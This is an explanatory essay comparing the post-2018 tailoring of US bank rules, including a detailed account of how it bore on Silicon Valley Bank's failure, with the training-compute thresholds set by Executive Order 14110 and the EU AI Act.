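FR 2052a, the Complex Institution Liquidity Monitoring Report, is the most important form in a bank run. It shows the Fed in detail how much cash a bank expects to receive and pay out, and when. A bank's category determined how often it filed the form, as well as most of its other duties. A companion rule in the Federal Register (2019) applied the same indicators to capital requirements and the liquidity coverage ratio.

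| Duty | Categories I and II | Category III | Category IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| FR 2052a | daily | daily with $75 billion or more of short-term wholesale funding, otherwise monthly | monthly |
| Stress test run by the Fed | every year | every year | every two years |
| Stress test run by the bank | every year | every two years | none |
| LCR | full | full with $75 billion or more of short-term wholesale funding, otherwise reduced | none, or reduced with $50 billion or more of short-term wholesale funding |
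| Unrealised losses on available-for-sale securities | count in capital | bank may leave them out | bank may leave them out |

The reduced LCR for Category IV multiplies expected outflows by 70%. A bank with expected outflows of $10 billion over 30 days would need $7 billion in easily sold assets instead of $10 billion.

The last row of the table covers losses on bonds that a bank has not sold. Suppose a bank has $15 billion in capital and $125 billion in risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for credit risk), which gives it a capital ratio of 12%. If its available-for-sale bonds have lost $2.5 billion after tax, a Category II bank would have to subtract the loss and report 10%, while a Category III or IV bank that had chosen to leave such losses out would still report 12%. Banks in every category could leave out losses on bonds they had classed as held to maturity, which they intended to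 keep until the borrower repaid.

Monthly reporting also meant older information. Category IV banks had ten days after the end of each month to file FR 2052a, so on May 9 the Fed's latest figures for such a bank could be from March 31. The original proposal would have given Category IV banks two days if they had at least $50 billion of short-term wholesale funding, but the final rule gave all of them ten. Other changes tightened reporting. Northern Trust, for example, had to switch from monthly to daily filing.

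Groups below $100 billion stopped filing FR 2052a. They also stopped filing FR Y-14, which supplies data for the Fed's stress tests, and FR Y-15, which supplies most of the risk indicators. They still filed their ordinary financial reports, but the Fed no longer received the standard figures that would have shown whether a $90 billion bank resembled the riskier banks above the threshold.

### What the law required and what the Fed chose

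The next table shows how duties changed for a US banking group with $150 billion in assets, little foreign business and less than $50 billion of short-term wholesale funding. It draws on the Congressional Research Service's comparison of old and new duties and on the tailoring rule.

| Duty | Before EGRRCPA | In Category IV | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test run by the bank | twice a year | none | Congress ended the requirement |
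| Stress test run by the Fed | every year | every two years | Congress said "periodic"; the Fed chose two years |
| LCR | milder version | none | the Fed and the other bank regulators |
| Internal liquidity stress test | monthly | quarterly | the Fed |
| Calculation of collateral positions | weekly | monthly | the Fed |
| Resolution plan for the whole group | yearly | none | the Fed and the FDIC |
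| FR 2052a | monthly | monthly | the Fed kept it |
| Capital plan | yearly | yearly | the Fed kept it |

The resolution plan had been less of a burden than it appears in the table, because regulators had been extending the deadlines to at least two years. EGRRCPA did not change a separate FDIC rule that required plans from large insured banks.

A bank of the same size with more than $10 billion of foreign exposure on its balance sheet could see a larger reduction in its requirements. Under the old rules, as a later Federal Reserve review explains, that exposure alone made the bank subject to the full LCR and required it to count unrealised losses on available-for-sale securities in its capital. The tailoring rule replaced the $10 billion test with a $75 billion threshold for cross-border activity. If the bank had, say, $20 billion of cross-border activity and no other high indicator, it went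 from the full LCR to no LCR requirement.

Commenters disagreed about how much of this Congress had intended. Some argued that EGRRCPA did not require the Fed to change anything for banks above $100 billion. Others thought Congress had meant to exempt nearly every bank below $250 billion, and that the Fed had to decide bank by bank rather than impose standards on a bank solely because it had $100 billion in assets. The Fed replied that the statute lists size as a factor and allows the Fed to apply standards to a whole class of banks.

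The Fed's reading of the text was the stronger one in that argument. But if the Fed could keep quarterly liquidity tests and monthly reports for all Category IV banks, it could also have kept monthly liquidity tests and a yearly stress test. Section 401 set a minimum for these banks and let the Fed go well above it. Congress did force the loosening for the tests that banks run themselves and for groups below $100 billion, but that does not explain why most Category IV banks lost the LCR.

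The higher threshold explains even less of the relief for Category III. The law mainly released smaller banks, and Section 401 left groups above $250 billion subject to all the standards. But it also required the Fed to tailor those standards to each bank or type of bank, which had previously been optional. The Fed let these groups run their own stress tests once every two years instead of twice a year. With the other regulators, it also eased the liquidity coverage ratio for those with less short-term wholesale funding and let all of them leave unrealised losses out of capital.

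### What people expected in 2018 and 2019

Supporters wanted duties that matched risk more closely. Jeb Hensarling, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, welcomed the Fed's proposal in *Hensarling Statement on Federal Reserve Supervision Proposal*. He argued that Dodd-Frank had hurt economic growth by imposing compliance obligations on financial firms out of proportion to the risk they posed. The low systemic importance scores of most regional banks support his claim that the obligations were disproportionate. The evidence for his claim about growth is weaker, because research on banks near the old thresholds found conflicting effects on lending.

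The Fed expected the tailoring rule to lower compliance costs "with minimal effects" on the safety of the banks or the stability of the system. It predicted no material change in the capital of groups above $100 billion, or in Category IV banks' liquidity buffers or exposure to liquidity risk. It reasoned in part that Category IV banks had more stable funding as a class and were less prone to disruptions even under stress. It also noted that groups below $100 billion already held far more liquid assets than their buffer requirement. These observations described the banks as they were in 2019, under the old rules or just after them, and a bank's funding can change much faster than a regulation.

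In March 2018 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, estimated that the Senate bill would add $671 million to federal deficits over ten years. It judged that the bill would make the failure of a bank with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets somewhat more likely, though still improbable in any one year. Estimates like this multiply a large loss by a small probability, so the CBO's modest total was compatible with a very expensive failure. If a law raised the chance of a $20 billion loss by half a percentage point, for instance, the expected cost would be only $100 million.

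Critics' comments on the rule focused on timing. Some warned that Category IV banks could take on more risk in the years when the Fed did not test them, and that investors would have less information. The Fed replied that it would still review these banks' capital every year and could order more frequent tests under the rule. One commenter asked the Fed to wait until the existing requirements had been in place for a full business cycle. By 2019 the US economy had been growing for about ten years, so nobody had seen how the post-crisis rules worked in a recession.

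Reg Report's 2019 entry on the rule records that the Fed's governors split in their votes on both the prudential standards and the resolution plans. Lael Brainard, the governor who voted against them, agreed that smaller and simpler banks should have lighter rules. But she objected that the changes went beyond what EGRRCPA required, particularly for banks with $250 billion to $700 billion in assets, and that they weakened the safeguards before a downturn had tested them.

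## 2019-2023: Silicon Valley Bank and the lighter rules

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits from venture capital funds and the technology companies they invested in. These customers built up large balances during the pandemic. Total assets at the parent company, SVB Financial Group, rose from about $71 billion at the end of 2019 to about $211 billion at the end of 2021. More than 98% of the group's assets were in the bank, so the group's figures are close to the bank's own.

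Few dispute what went wrong with the bank's finances. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* recounts that SVB used the deposits to buy long-dated Treasury bonds, which lost value when the Fed raised interest rates. Customers were meanwhile spending their cash, so SVB had to sell bonds at a loss to pay them. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that SVB announced a $1.8 billion after-tax loss on securities sales on March 8, 2023, and said it wanted to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more, and regulators closed it on March 10. Ninety-four percent of its deposits were uninsured.

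People still disagree about why supervisors did not step in earlier and how much the 2018 and 2019 changes contributed to the delay.

### Duties that arrived after the growth

SVB's assets grew from $71 billion to $211 billion in eight quarters, an average of about 15% a quarter. A bank's category depended on its average assets over four quarters, which trail its latest balance sheet by about a quarter and a half when it grows steadily. At 15% a quarter, a bank whose average had just reached $100 billion would already have a little over $120 billion. SVB's average passed $100 billion in 2021. The Fed first listed the group in Category IV, the lightest category, in November of that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023). By the end of December, the group had more than twice the $100 billion in assets at which the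 category began.

Averaging delayed SVB's duties by a few months, and the phase-in periods, which gave banks time to prepare for each duty, delayed them much longer. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led an internal review of the bank's failure, which the Federal Reserve (2023) published on April 28, 2023. The review's chapter on regulation compares SVB's actual duties with those it would have had if Congress and the Fed had not changed the earlier rules.

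| Duty | Under the earlier rules | Under the lighter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the Fed's stress tests (FR Y-14) | from 2018 | from 2021 |
| First capital plan | April 2019 | April 2022 |
| First stress test run by the Fed | 2020 | 2024 |
| Stress tests run by the bank | twice a year | none after 2018 |
| First resolution plan for the group | July 2019, before extensions | none |
| Unrealised losses on available-for-sale securities | count in capital from 2021 | left out |
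| Internal liquidity stress test | monthly | quarterly, from the third quarter of 2022 |
| LCR | full | reduced, from the fourth quarter of 2023 |

SVB crossed $100 billion in 2021, but its first Fed stress test was not due until 2024. A group that crossed by September 30 had until January 1 of the second calendar year afterwards to comply, which gave SVB until the start of 2023. There was no test for SVB that year because the Fed tested Category IV groups, including SVB, only in even-numbered years.

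The two-year cycle probably made no difference to the outcome, because even a test in 2023 would have come too late. The Fed would have notified SVB of its new capital requirement by the end of June, and the bank failed in March. The phase-in mattered, because without it the Fed could have tested SVB in 2022. The higher threshold mattered more, because under the old $50 billion threshold the Fed would have tested SVB in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and would have received a capital plan before deposits began to surge.

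Other requirements took effect when SVB's bonds were already losing value. The bank began filing FR 2052a, the Fed's detailed liquidity report, in January 2022, and its first capital plan was due on April 5. In December, its short-term wholesale funding reached $50 billion on the Fed's weighted measure, which triggered the reduced liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) requirement. SVB would not have had to meet that requirement until the fourth quarter of 2023.

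Giving a bank a year or two to comply after it crosses a size threshold does little harm if the bank grows slowly, because it will have changed little by the time the rules apply. But SVB had added about two-thirds of its end-2021 assets in the previous two years. Its growth was over by the time most of the duties began, and its assets were about the same at the end of 2022 as at the start.

### The liquidity ratio SVB did not have to meet

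The full LCR is the most closely studied of the missing duties. It requires:

LCR = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress ≥ 100%

The bank calculates the outflows by multiplying the amount of each kind of funding by a withdrawal rate set in the rule. It then adds other demands for cash, such as customers drawing on promised loans, and subtracts the payments it expects to receive. For example, $50 billion of deposits with a 40% withdrawal rate would add $20 billion to the outflows.

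Federal Reserve staff calculated what SVB's full LCR would have been at the end of each month from March 2022, and it was below 100% every time. The ratio started at 99.3%, fell to 73.2% in September, recovered to 90.8% in December and was 82.6% at the end of February 2023. The staff estimated that SVB was about $8 billion short of the liquid assets it would have needed in December and about $14 billion short in February.

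Finadium, a capital markets research firm, reports that the Yale Program on Financial Stability used SVB's public accounts to calculate a lower ratio of liquid assets to outflows, 75% at the end of 2022, which is a shortfall of $18 billion. The other estimate, a shortfall of $8 billion or 9.2% of outflows, implies outflows of about $87 billion and liquid assets of about $79 billion.

| Estimate | LCR | Shortfall | Implied outflows | Implied liquid assets |
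|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, December 2022 | 90.8% | $8 billion | about $87 billion | about $79 billion |
| Yale, end of 2022 | 75% | $18 billion | about $72 billion | about $54 billion |
| Federal Reserve, February 2023 | 82.6% | $14 billion | about $80 billion | about $66 billion |

Yale's estimate of outflows is lower than the Fed's, which alone would have given SVB a higher ratio. Yale's ratio is lower because it implies about $25 billion less in liquid assets. The two estimates probably differ over which of SVB's securities qualified, since the LCR rule limits the mix of assets a bank can count and public financial statements give less detail than FR 2052a. Outflows are also hard to estimate from outside the bank, because the rule applies a lower withdrawal rate to the accounts companies use for payroll and payments than to their other uninsured accounts, and financial statements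 don't separate the two.

These choices can change whether the bank passes. Dividing the Fed's implied liquid assets by Yale's implied outflows would give about 110%, which is a pass. The Fed's estimate deserves more weight because its staff had the bank's own detailed filings, but the size of the shortfall is less certain than a figure like 90.8% suggests.

Even if SVB had met the LCR requirement, it would not necessarily have survived. Christopher Russo (2023), the Republican chief economist of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, argued that SVB would have needed an LCR of 200% to withstand outflows of $142 billion in two days. He estimated that a ratio of 100% would have reduced the risk of the bank running out of cash by less than 1%. About $100 billion of the $142 billion was money the bank expected to lose on March 10, the day it closed. Using the Fed's implied outflows for February,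 SVB would have needed a ratio closer to 175%, still far above any requirement.

Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, notes that more deposits left SVB and Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, in a single day than the LCR had assumed would leave in a month. The $40 billion that left SVB on March 9 was about half of the monthly outflows implied by the Fed's figures, though those also include items other than deposits. The $100 billion expected to leave the next day was more than the rule allowed for.

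Russo makes a strong case that the LCR would not have enabled SVB to survive the run, but a weaker case that it could not have prevented the run. If SVB had been required to keep its ratio above 100%, it would have had to act in the spring of 2022, when the ratio was slightly below that level, and to publish the ratio every quarter. It might have held more cash and avoided the sale that frightened its depositors. But it could also have met the requirement by holding more long-dated Treasuries. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the LCR gives Treasuries the most favourable treatment, regardless of whether their market value has fallen.

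Under the earlier rules, SVB's size alone would have subjected it only to the reduced liquidity coverage ratio (LCR). It would have faced the full LCR because its foreign exposure passed $10 billion in the second quarter of 2020, though the Federal Reserve acknowledged that the bank might have kept its exposure lower to avoid this. SVB would then probably have passed, since Federal Reserve staff estimated that it would have met the reduced LCR in every month from March 2022, with ratios between 101.8% and 103.1%. The old foreign-exposure test would have subjected SVB to the full LCR largely by luck, because the bank's main weaknesses were its bonds and its uninsured depositors.

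The reduced ratios look inconsistent with the full ones. Cutting the outflows by 30% should raise December's ratio from 90.8% to about 130%, yet the estimate is 103.1%. This is probably because the LCR rule restricts how much of a subsidiary bank's surplus liquidity its parent can count. Since the subsidiary held nearly everything, the group's ratio would have stayed just above 100% however large the surplus was.

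SVB would also have met another liquidity requirement, the net stable funding ratio, which compares a bank's stable funding over a year with the amount its assets require. The ratio treats most deposits as 90% or 95% stable, but SVB's deposits proved far less stable than that.

### Stress tests and unrealised losses

Under the earlier rules, SVB would have gone through three Fed stress tests before it failed. Those tests would have helped only if they had covered rising interest rates, which caused SVB's losses. In the Fed's 2022 scenario for a severe recession, interest rates on Treasuries fell and stayed very low.

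Falling rates make existing bonds more valuable. A ten-year bond that pays 2% a year rises to about 109% of its face value if the market rate drops to 1%. In the 2022 scenario, SVB's large bond portfolio would therefore have looked like a strength, and a good result might have reassured the bank's managers and supervisors.

The tests that SVB would have run itself are a better argument for the earlier rules. The bank had run one every year from 2014 to 2018, when EGRRCPA ended the requirement. Under the earlier rules, it would have had to run two a year as a larger group and include scenarios based on its own weaknesses. A sharp rise in interest rates was an obvious scenario for a bank with so many long-dated bonds, but SVB's managers would have made the choice. McMurray's *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?* reports that SVB sold its interest-rate hedges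 in 2022, and that one Fed employee said its managers thought rates were peaking. If so, they might not have tested a large rise very seriously.

Unrealised losses would have shown up in SVB's capital without anyone having to imagine a scenario. At the end of 2022, its available-for-sale securities had cost $28.6 billion and were worth $26.1 billion. After tax and other adjustments, the earlier rules would have taken $1.9 billion off its common equity tier 1 (CET1), the strongest form of capital, which consists mainly of shareholders' money:

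reported: $13.7 billion, or 12.1% of risk-weighted assets

with the losses counted: $11.8 billion, or 10.4%

SVB needed a capital ratio of 4.5%, plus a buffer of 2.5% to pay dividends without restriction. At 10.4% it would still have been well above the 7% total, so the loss would not have triggered any automatic limit. The change would have mattered more as a warning, because investors would have seen the ratio fall as losses grew from early 2022 to their peak in the third quarter. The Federal Reserve suggested that SVB might have raised capital or made different business decisions.

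Most of SVB's unrealised losses were on bonds classed as held to maturity, and the earlier rules also let banks leave those losses out of their capital ratios. In September 2026 a second review, by the consulting firm Starling, found that SVB's unrealised losses on securities exceeded its capital. If "capital" here means the $13.7 billion of CET1, the held-to-maturity bonds must have accounted for more than $11 billion of the losses. A capital ratio that included all the unrealised losses would have been around zero, but no US rule before or after 2018 required banks to report one.

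### What the Fed already had

Some of the information that might have revealed SVB's problems never existed because no rule required it, and some came too late. The Fed had much of the rest in 2022.

| Information | Position before the failure |
|---|---|
| Stress tests run by the bank | not required after 2018 |
| Published LCR | not required |
| Resolution plan for the group | not required |
| Results of a Fed stress test | due in 2024 |
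| Resolution plan for the bank alone | filed in December 2022, describing the end of 2021 |
| Detailed monthly liquidity data | available from January 2022 |
| Losses on available-for-sale securities | available in ordinary quarterly reports |

Fed staff estimated SVB's LCR after the bank failed, using the FR 2052a reports it had been filing since January 2022. By 2022, the lighter rules had removed SVB's obligation to meet the ratio and publish it, but the Fed still had the data to calculate it at the time.

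According to PYMNTS's *New SVB Report Says Finance Risks Can't Be Handled at Meetings Speed*, SVB's improved liquidity framework projected a $35 billion funding gap in a 30-day stress test in April 2022. That test was designed around SVB's own depositors, and it showed a much larger problem than the standard ratio did. The full LCR would have been 97.8% at the end of that month, only slightly below the requirement. SVB did not have to hold enough liquid assets to pass such internal tests until the third quarter, and it did not hold enough before it failed.

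The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the Barr review, describes quarterly screens that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco used to spot weak banks. SVB failed the earnings screens from the first quarter of 2022 and the liquidity screen from the fourth quarter. A monitoring report from the first half of 2022 rated the bank high risk for its deposit mix, but only medium risk for unrealised losses.

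Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reports that SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers. But examiners did not issue a finding on interest-rate risk until November 2022, and a planned downgrade of the bank's rating came too late. SVB's warnings may also have stood out less because many other large banks had them. Fewer than half of the large banks the Fed supervised had satisfactory ratings for capital, liquidity and governance in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service.

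The enhanced standards for risk management still applied to banks with $50 billion or more in assets, including SVB, but they had limited effect. SVB reportedly had no permanent chief risk officer from April 2022 to January 2023.

By 2022, missing data were not the main reason the Fed failed to act. But from 2019 to 2021, when SVB was taking in deposits and buying bonds, the Fed received no stress-test results or FR 2052a reports from the bank, and better information might have changed what SVB bought. By March 2022 SVB already held the bonds, and anything it did about them was likely to be expensive.

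### The dispute over blame

In his opening letter, Barr calls SVB's failure "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank". He writes that its managers failed to manage basic interest-rate and liquidity risk, its directors failed to hold them accountable, and Fed supervisors failed to act forcefully enough. The review also found that recent policy changes "impeded effective supervision" by lowering standards, adding complexity and encouraging a less assertive approach, according to Banking Exchange's *Fed Lists Supervisory Failings in SVB Collapse*.

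That finding combines two possible effects of the 2018–2019 changes. The changes removed or delayed specific duties for SVB, which anyone can check in the regulations. Supervisors may also have become more hesitant because they thought their superiors wanted lighter supervision. This second effect is much harder to establish because no regulation required it.

The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2023) reviewed the Fed's supervision of SVB from January 2018 to March 2023. Some of its recommendations concerned how the Fed moves a growing bank from the teams that supervise regional banks to those that supervise large ones. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, senators cite both this report and the Barr review as finding that the tailoring rule contributed to the problem. They write that the inspector general considered tailoring a key reason why supervision fell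 behind SVB's growth.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, produced a third official report. It found the same financial problems at SVB as the other two, according to American Banker. Stephen Scott, Starling's founder, accepted that the three reports overlap a great deal, but he thought their conclusions about poor governance and weak supervision lacked detail.

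Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor, was unhappy with the official account from the start. In October 2023, ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023) reported her complaint that the Fed's internal reviews had not reached consistent conclusions. The Barr review was limited because Fed staff were examining their own institution and did so in under seven weeks. The Federal Reserve (2023) warned in its preface that the staff had the benefit of hindsight and that more time could lead to different conclusions. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, also criticised the review for not mentioning that SVB's chief executive had sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised his bank.

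Bowman later succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision and commissioned a review from Starling, a behavioural science firm that also sells risk management software. She presented its preliminary findings on September 18, 2026. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports Bowman's summary that supervisors "knew, or should have known" about SVB's vulnerabilities as early as March 2022. They delayed because of a long-standing culture of risk aversion, in which examiners felt safer doing nothing than risking a mistake, and because nobody was sure who had the authority to decide. Bowman said the 2018 tailoring mandate had not caused the delays. She also cleared Randal Quarles, the vice chair who had led the 2019 changes, noting that he had left the post in October 2021.

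The Barr review and the Starling findings describe similar behaviour but disagree about its cause. According to the senators' letter, the Barr review found that staff felt they had to gather more evidence before acting. Starling found that they wanted to be certain. Barr's team linked the hesitation to recent policy, while Starling linked it to an older culture. If the culture was older, supervisors should have been just as slow with similar banks before 2018. The public cannot check this, because the Fed did not release Starling's full report with the speech. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, says the preliminary version assesses the conclusions of the three government reviews. Starling has also gathered new testimony, including interviews with 16 San Francisco Fed employees. One who worked on liquidity supervision said that the 2021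 review of SVB had found weaknesses in every area it covered.

Quarles's departure date shows that he was not telling examiners what to do in 2022, but habits they picked up while he was in charge could have lasted. Daniel Tarullo, the former Fed governor who had helped run the stricter rules, asked whether supervisors had felt inhibited. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog thinks Tarullo's question is worth asking but doubts that anyone can fairly tell a supervisor who felt inhibited from one who simply made a mistake.

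Critics also doubted Starling's independence. Quarles had done work for the firm, and Gary Cohn, who had argued for a much higher threshold as President Trump's economic adviser, was on its advisory board. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators reminded Bowman that she had voted for the 2019 changes. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called the findings an attempt to rewrite history. Some former Fed employees refused to be interviewed, so Starling's account may lack their side, but the firm did speak to several of SVB's independent directors, whose views Scott said were missing from the earlier record.

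These connections are a reason to want the full report, but they don't make the findings false. The claim that supervisors had enough information by March 2022 has good support in the Barr review's own evidence, including the failed earnings screens and the liquidity filings. Bowman said only that tailoring did not cause the delays in supervisory action. Even if she is right, SVB had fewer requirements to meet, and the earlier rules might have led it to hold more capital and liquid assets before any examiner needed to intervene.

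Starling's findings also give some support to fixed requirements. A bank with an LCR of 90% is in breach of a 100% requirement whether or not its examiner is confident. Without the requirement, an examiner has to decide that 90% is too low for that bank, persuade colleagues and defend the decision to the bank's managers. If examiners are as cautious as Starling found, replacing automatic requirements with their judgement is riskier than it would be if they were bolder.

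Bowman has drawn a different lesson, that the Fed should make its supervisors act sooner on serious financial risks. Examination teams must now report monthly to senior officials on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. In October 2026 she announced a reorganisation of supervision into five regions, each with one accountable leader, and blamed the growing number of committees for slow decisions, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). She has also cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30%, so fewer staff will have to act faster. She was also planning to change the asset thresholds.

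### Banks with no holding company

Signature Bank failed the same weekend as SVB, and First Republic failed on May 1, 2023. Both had over $100 billion in assets, but neither had a holding company. The enhanced standards applied to holding companies, so both banks were outside the four categories regardless of size, and restoring the $50 billion threshold would not have brought them in.

Both banks still had to meet ordinary capital requirements. The FDIC, their main federal supervisor, had its own guidelines for examining large banks and could have pressed them about their uninsured deposits without a special rule. But because the reporting system was built around holding companies, the Fed had no standard way to compare the two banks with SVB, even though a run on any of the three could easily spread to the others.

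Once the runs began, regulators invoked a legal exception for systemic risk, which allowed the FDIC to protect all the uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature. Supporters of the 2018 law had argued that banks with less than $250 billion in assets were less likely to threaten the financial system. The Congressional Research Service notes that the danger in this case arguably came from the fear that runs would spread rather than from direct links between the banks. Two regional banks, one of which was not subject to the enhanced standards, led to the kind of emergency guarantee those standards were meant to make unnecessary.

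## 2023-2024: Why governments chose training compute

On October 30, 2023, seven months after SVB failed, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which set the US government's first reporting thresholds based on training compute. The European Union adopted its AI Act the following June, with a threshold ten times lower. In 2024, California's legislature also passed a bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

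### Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. These are general models that perform well at tasks that threaten security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Deciding whether a model fits this definition takes judgement, so the order also set numerical thresholds, which applied until the department chose its own.

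| What the company trained or owned | Reporting started above |
|---|---|
| Any model | 10^26 operations in total |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | 10^23 operations in total |
| A computing cluster in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | 10^20 operations per second |

The cluster threshold measures computing speed rather than total operations. A cluster at the threshold would need about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and at its full theoretical speed it would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

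Developers had to describe their training plans and how they protected the training process from attack. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the parameter values a thief would need to run a copy) and how the weights were guarded. They had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to behave harmfully, such as by helping with biological weapons or finding flaws in software. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

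The order did not require anyone to run these tests or guard the weights. Heim and Koessler think it still put strong pressure on companies to do both, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

They are less sure about the biology threshold. Tools that predict protein structures, for example, generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so many more laboratories could reach a threshold low enough to cover them. There was also little research on whether more compute makes such tools more capable, and data quality seemed to matter more than compute.

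The Commerce Department sent its first mandatory survey to developers on January 26, 2024. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Each quarter, a company would tell the bureau if it planned a training run above 10^26 operations or a large new computing cluster in the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have to keep filing for seven more quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report.

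Under these deadlines, the bureau would often have learned of a large model before training began, whereas SVB's first Fed stress test was due years after the bank crossed $100 billion in assets.

The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold and left biology models to a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. It also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Without such a rule, two companies' totals for the same training run could differ by a factor of two.

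The burden would have been small by the standards of bank regulation. Federal Register (2024) estimates that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that answering would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies. By comparison, some banks' resolution plans ran to tens of thousands of pages. The notice also acknowledges that the order's minimum threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use".

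The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The bureau therefore justified the reports largely on military grounds, such as the need to know whether American models were reliable enough to build into weapons and whether adversaries could misuse them. The law also kept the answers confidential, so the public would not have learned much from the reports.

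The reporting system never became permanent. AGORA (2024), a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (The White House, 2025, letter to Congress). He could remove the AI thresholds on his own because Congress had never voted on them, whereas raising the $50 billion bank threshold had taken years of argument and an act of Congress.

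### The EU's presumption

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which roughly means the potential to cause large-scale harm. Under *Article 51*, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

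*Article 52* of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the compute threshold or the provider learns that it will. Since developers can estimate compute in advance, the two weeks could begin before training does. Besides notifying the Commission, the provider must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or attack.

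The provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. According to the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* page, the provider must offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The word "exceptionally" suggests that lawmakers expected few providers to succeed.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, describes this power as a complement to the threshold, for models with equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII of the act lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, and the training compute. The Commission may infer compute from the estimated cost, time or energy of training,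 according to the compliance firm Prighter's *Annex XIII* page. It must also consider how widely the model is used. The act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered businesses there use it, so a small but very popular model could qualify.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use training compute only as a first filter, because it is easy to apply but a crude guide to risk. Thorough testing of a model's capabilities is a better guide, but it is slow, expensive and open to dispute. They conclude that compute should trigger only light, reversible duties, and that burdensome or permanent ones should depend on capability tests. For example, a developer might protect a model's weights as a precaution during training, then relax that protection if tests show that the model is not dangerous.

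Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. The number of users doesn't determine what a platform must do about any risk it finds.

The argument depends first on a link between compute and risk, and the evidence for that link gets weaker at each step. The first step, from compute to loss, rests on scaling laws. Researchers measured models trained with different amounts of compute and found that loss falls fairly smoothly as compute rises. This pattern comes from past models, so it could stop holding if developers changed how they build them.

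The second step, from loss to capabilities, is less regular. Models generally do better on tests as their loss falls, but on some tasks larger models have done worse, and on others performance has jumped. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes how early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance rose well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers, but the article argues that a nearly correct answer is often useless in practice. Jumps are a good reason to examine any model much larger than its predecessors, but they also make it hard to predict which abilities will appear at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

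The last step in the argument, from capabilities to risk, is supported mostly by reasoning. A more capable model can help with more dangerous tasks, and more people will rely on it, but it may also make fewer mistakes and be harder to trick. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

The claim that developers can estimate compute before training has better support. A large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so a company has to estimate the compute in advance to set its own budget. The claim that outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure is plausible but was largely untested in 2024. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules for a version of this check, under which US cloud companies would have reported foreign customers that trained large models. A developer that owns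 its data centres has no cloud provider to confirm its figure, though the order's cluster reports would have given officials a rough idea of what it could train.

Heim and Koessler also argue that training compute is hard to game, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a less capable model. They compare it with direct capability tests and with "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods by estimating how much compute an older method would have needed to reach the same performance.

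| Property | Training compute | Capability tests | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | crudely | better, but imperfectly | depends on the performance measure |
| Easy to measure | yes | no | no |
| Hard to game | mostly | no | depends on the performance measure |
| Known before training | yes | no | no |
| Outsiders can check it | yes | with difficulty | with difficulty |

This comparison supports using compute to choose which models to test, but it doesn't show that the chosen models are dangerous. The argument fits the AI Act less well than the US order, because the act's threshold also triggers duties to reduce risks and secure the model. Heim and Koessler answer that the act's codes of practice can vary those duties according to test results, and that a provider can challenge the presumption.

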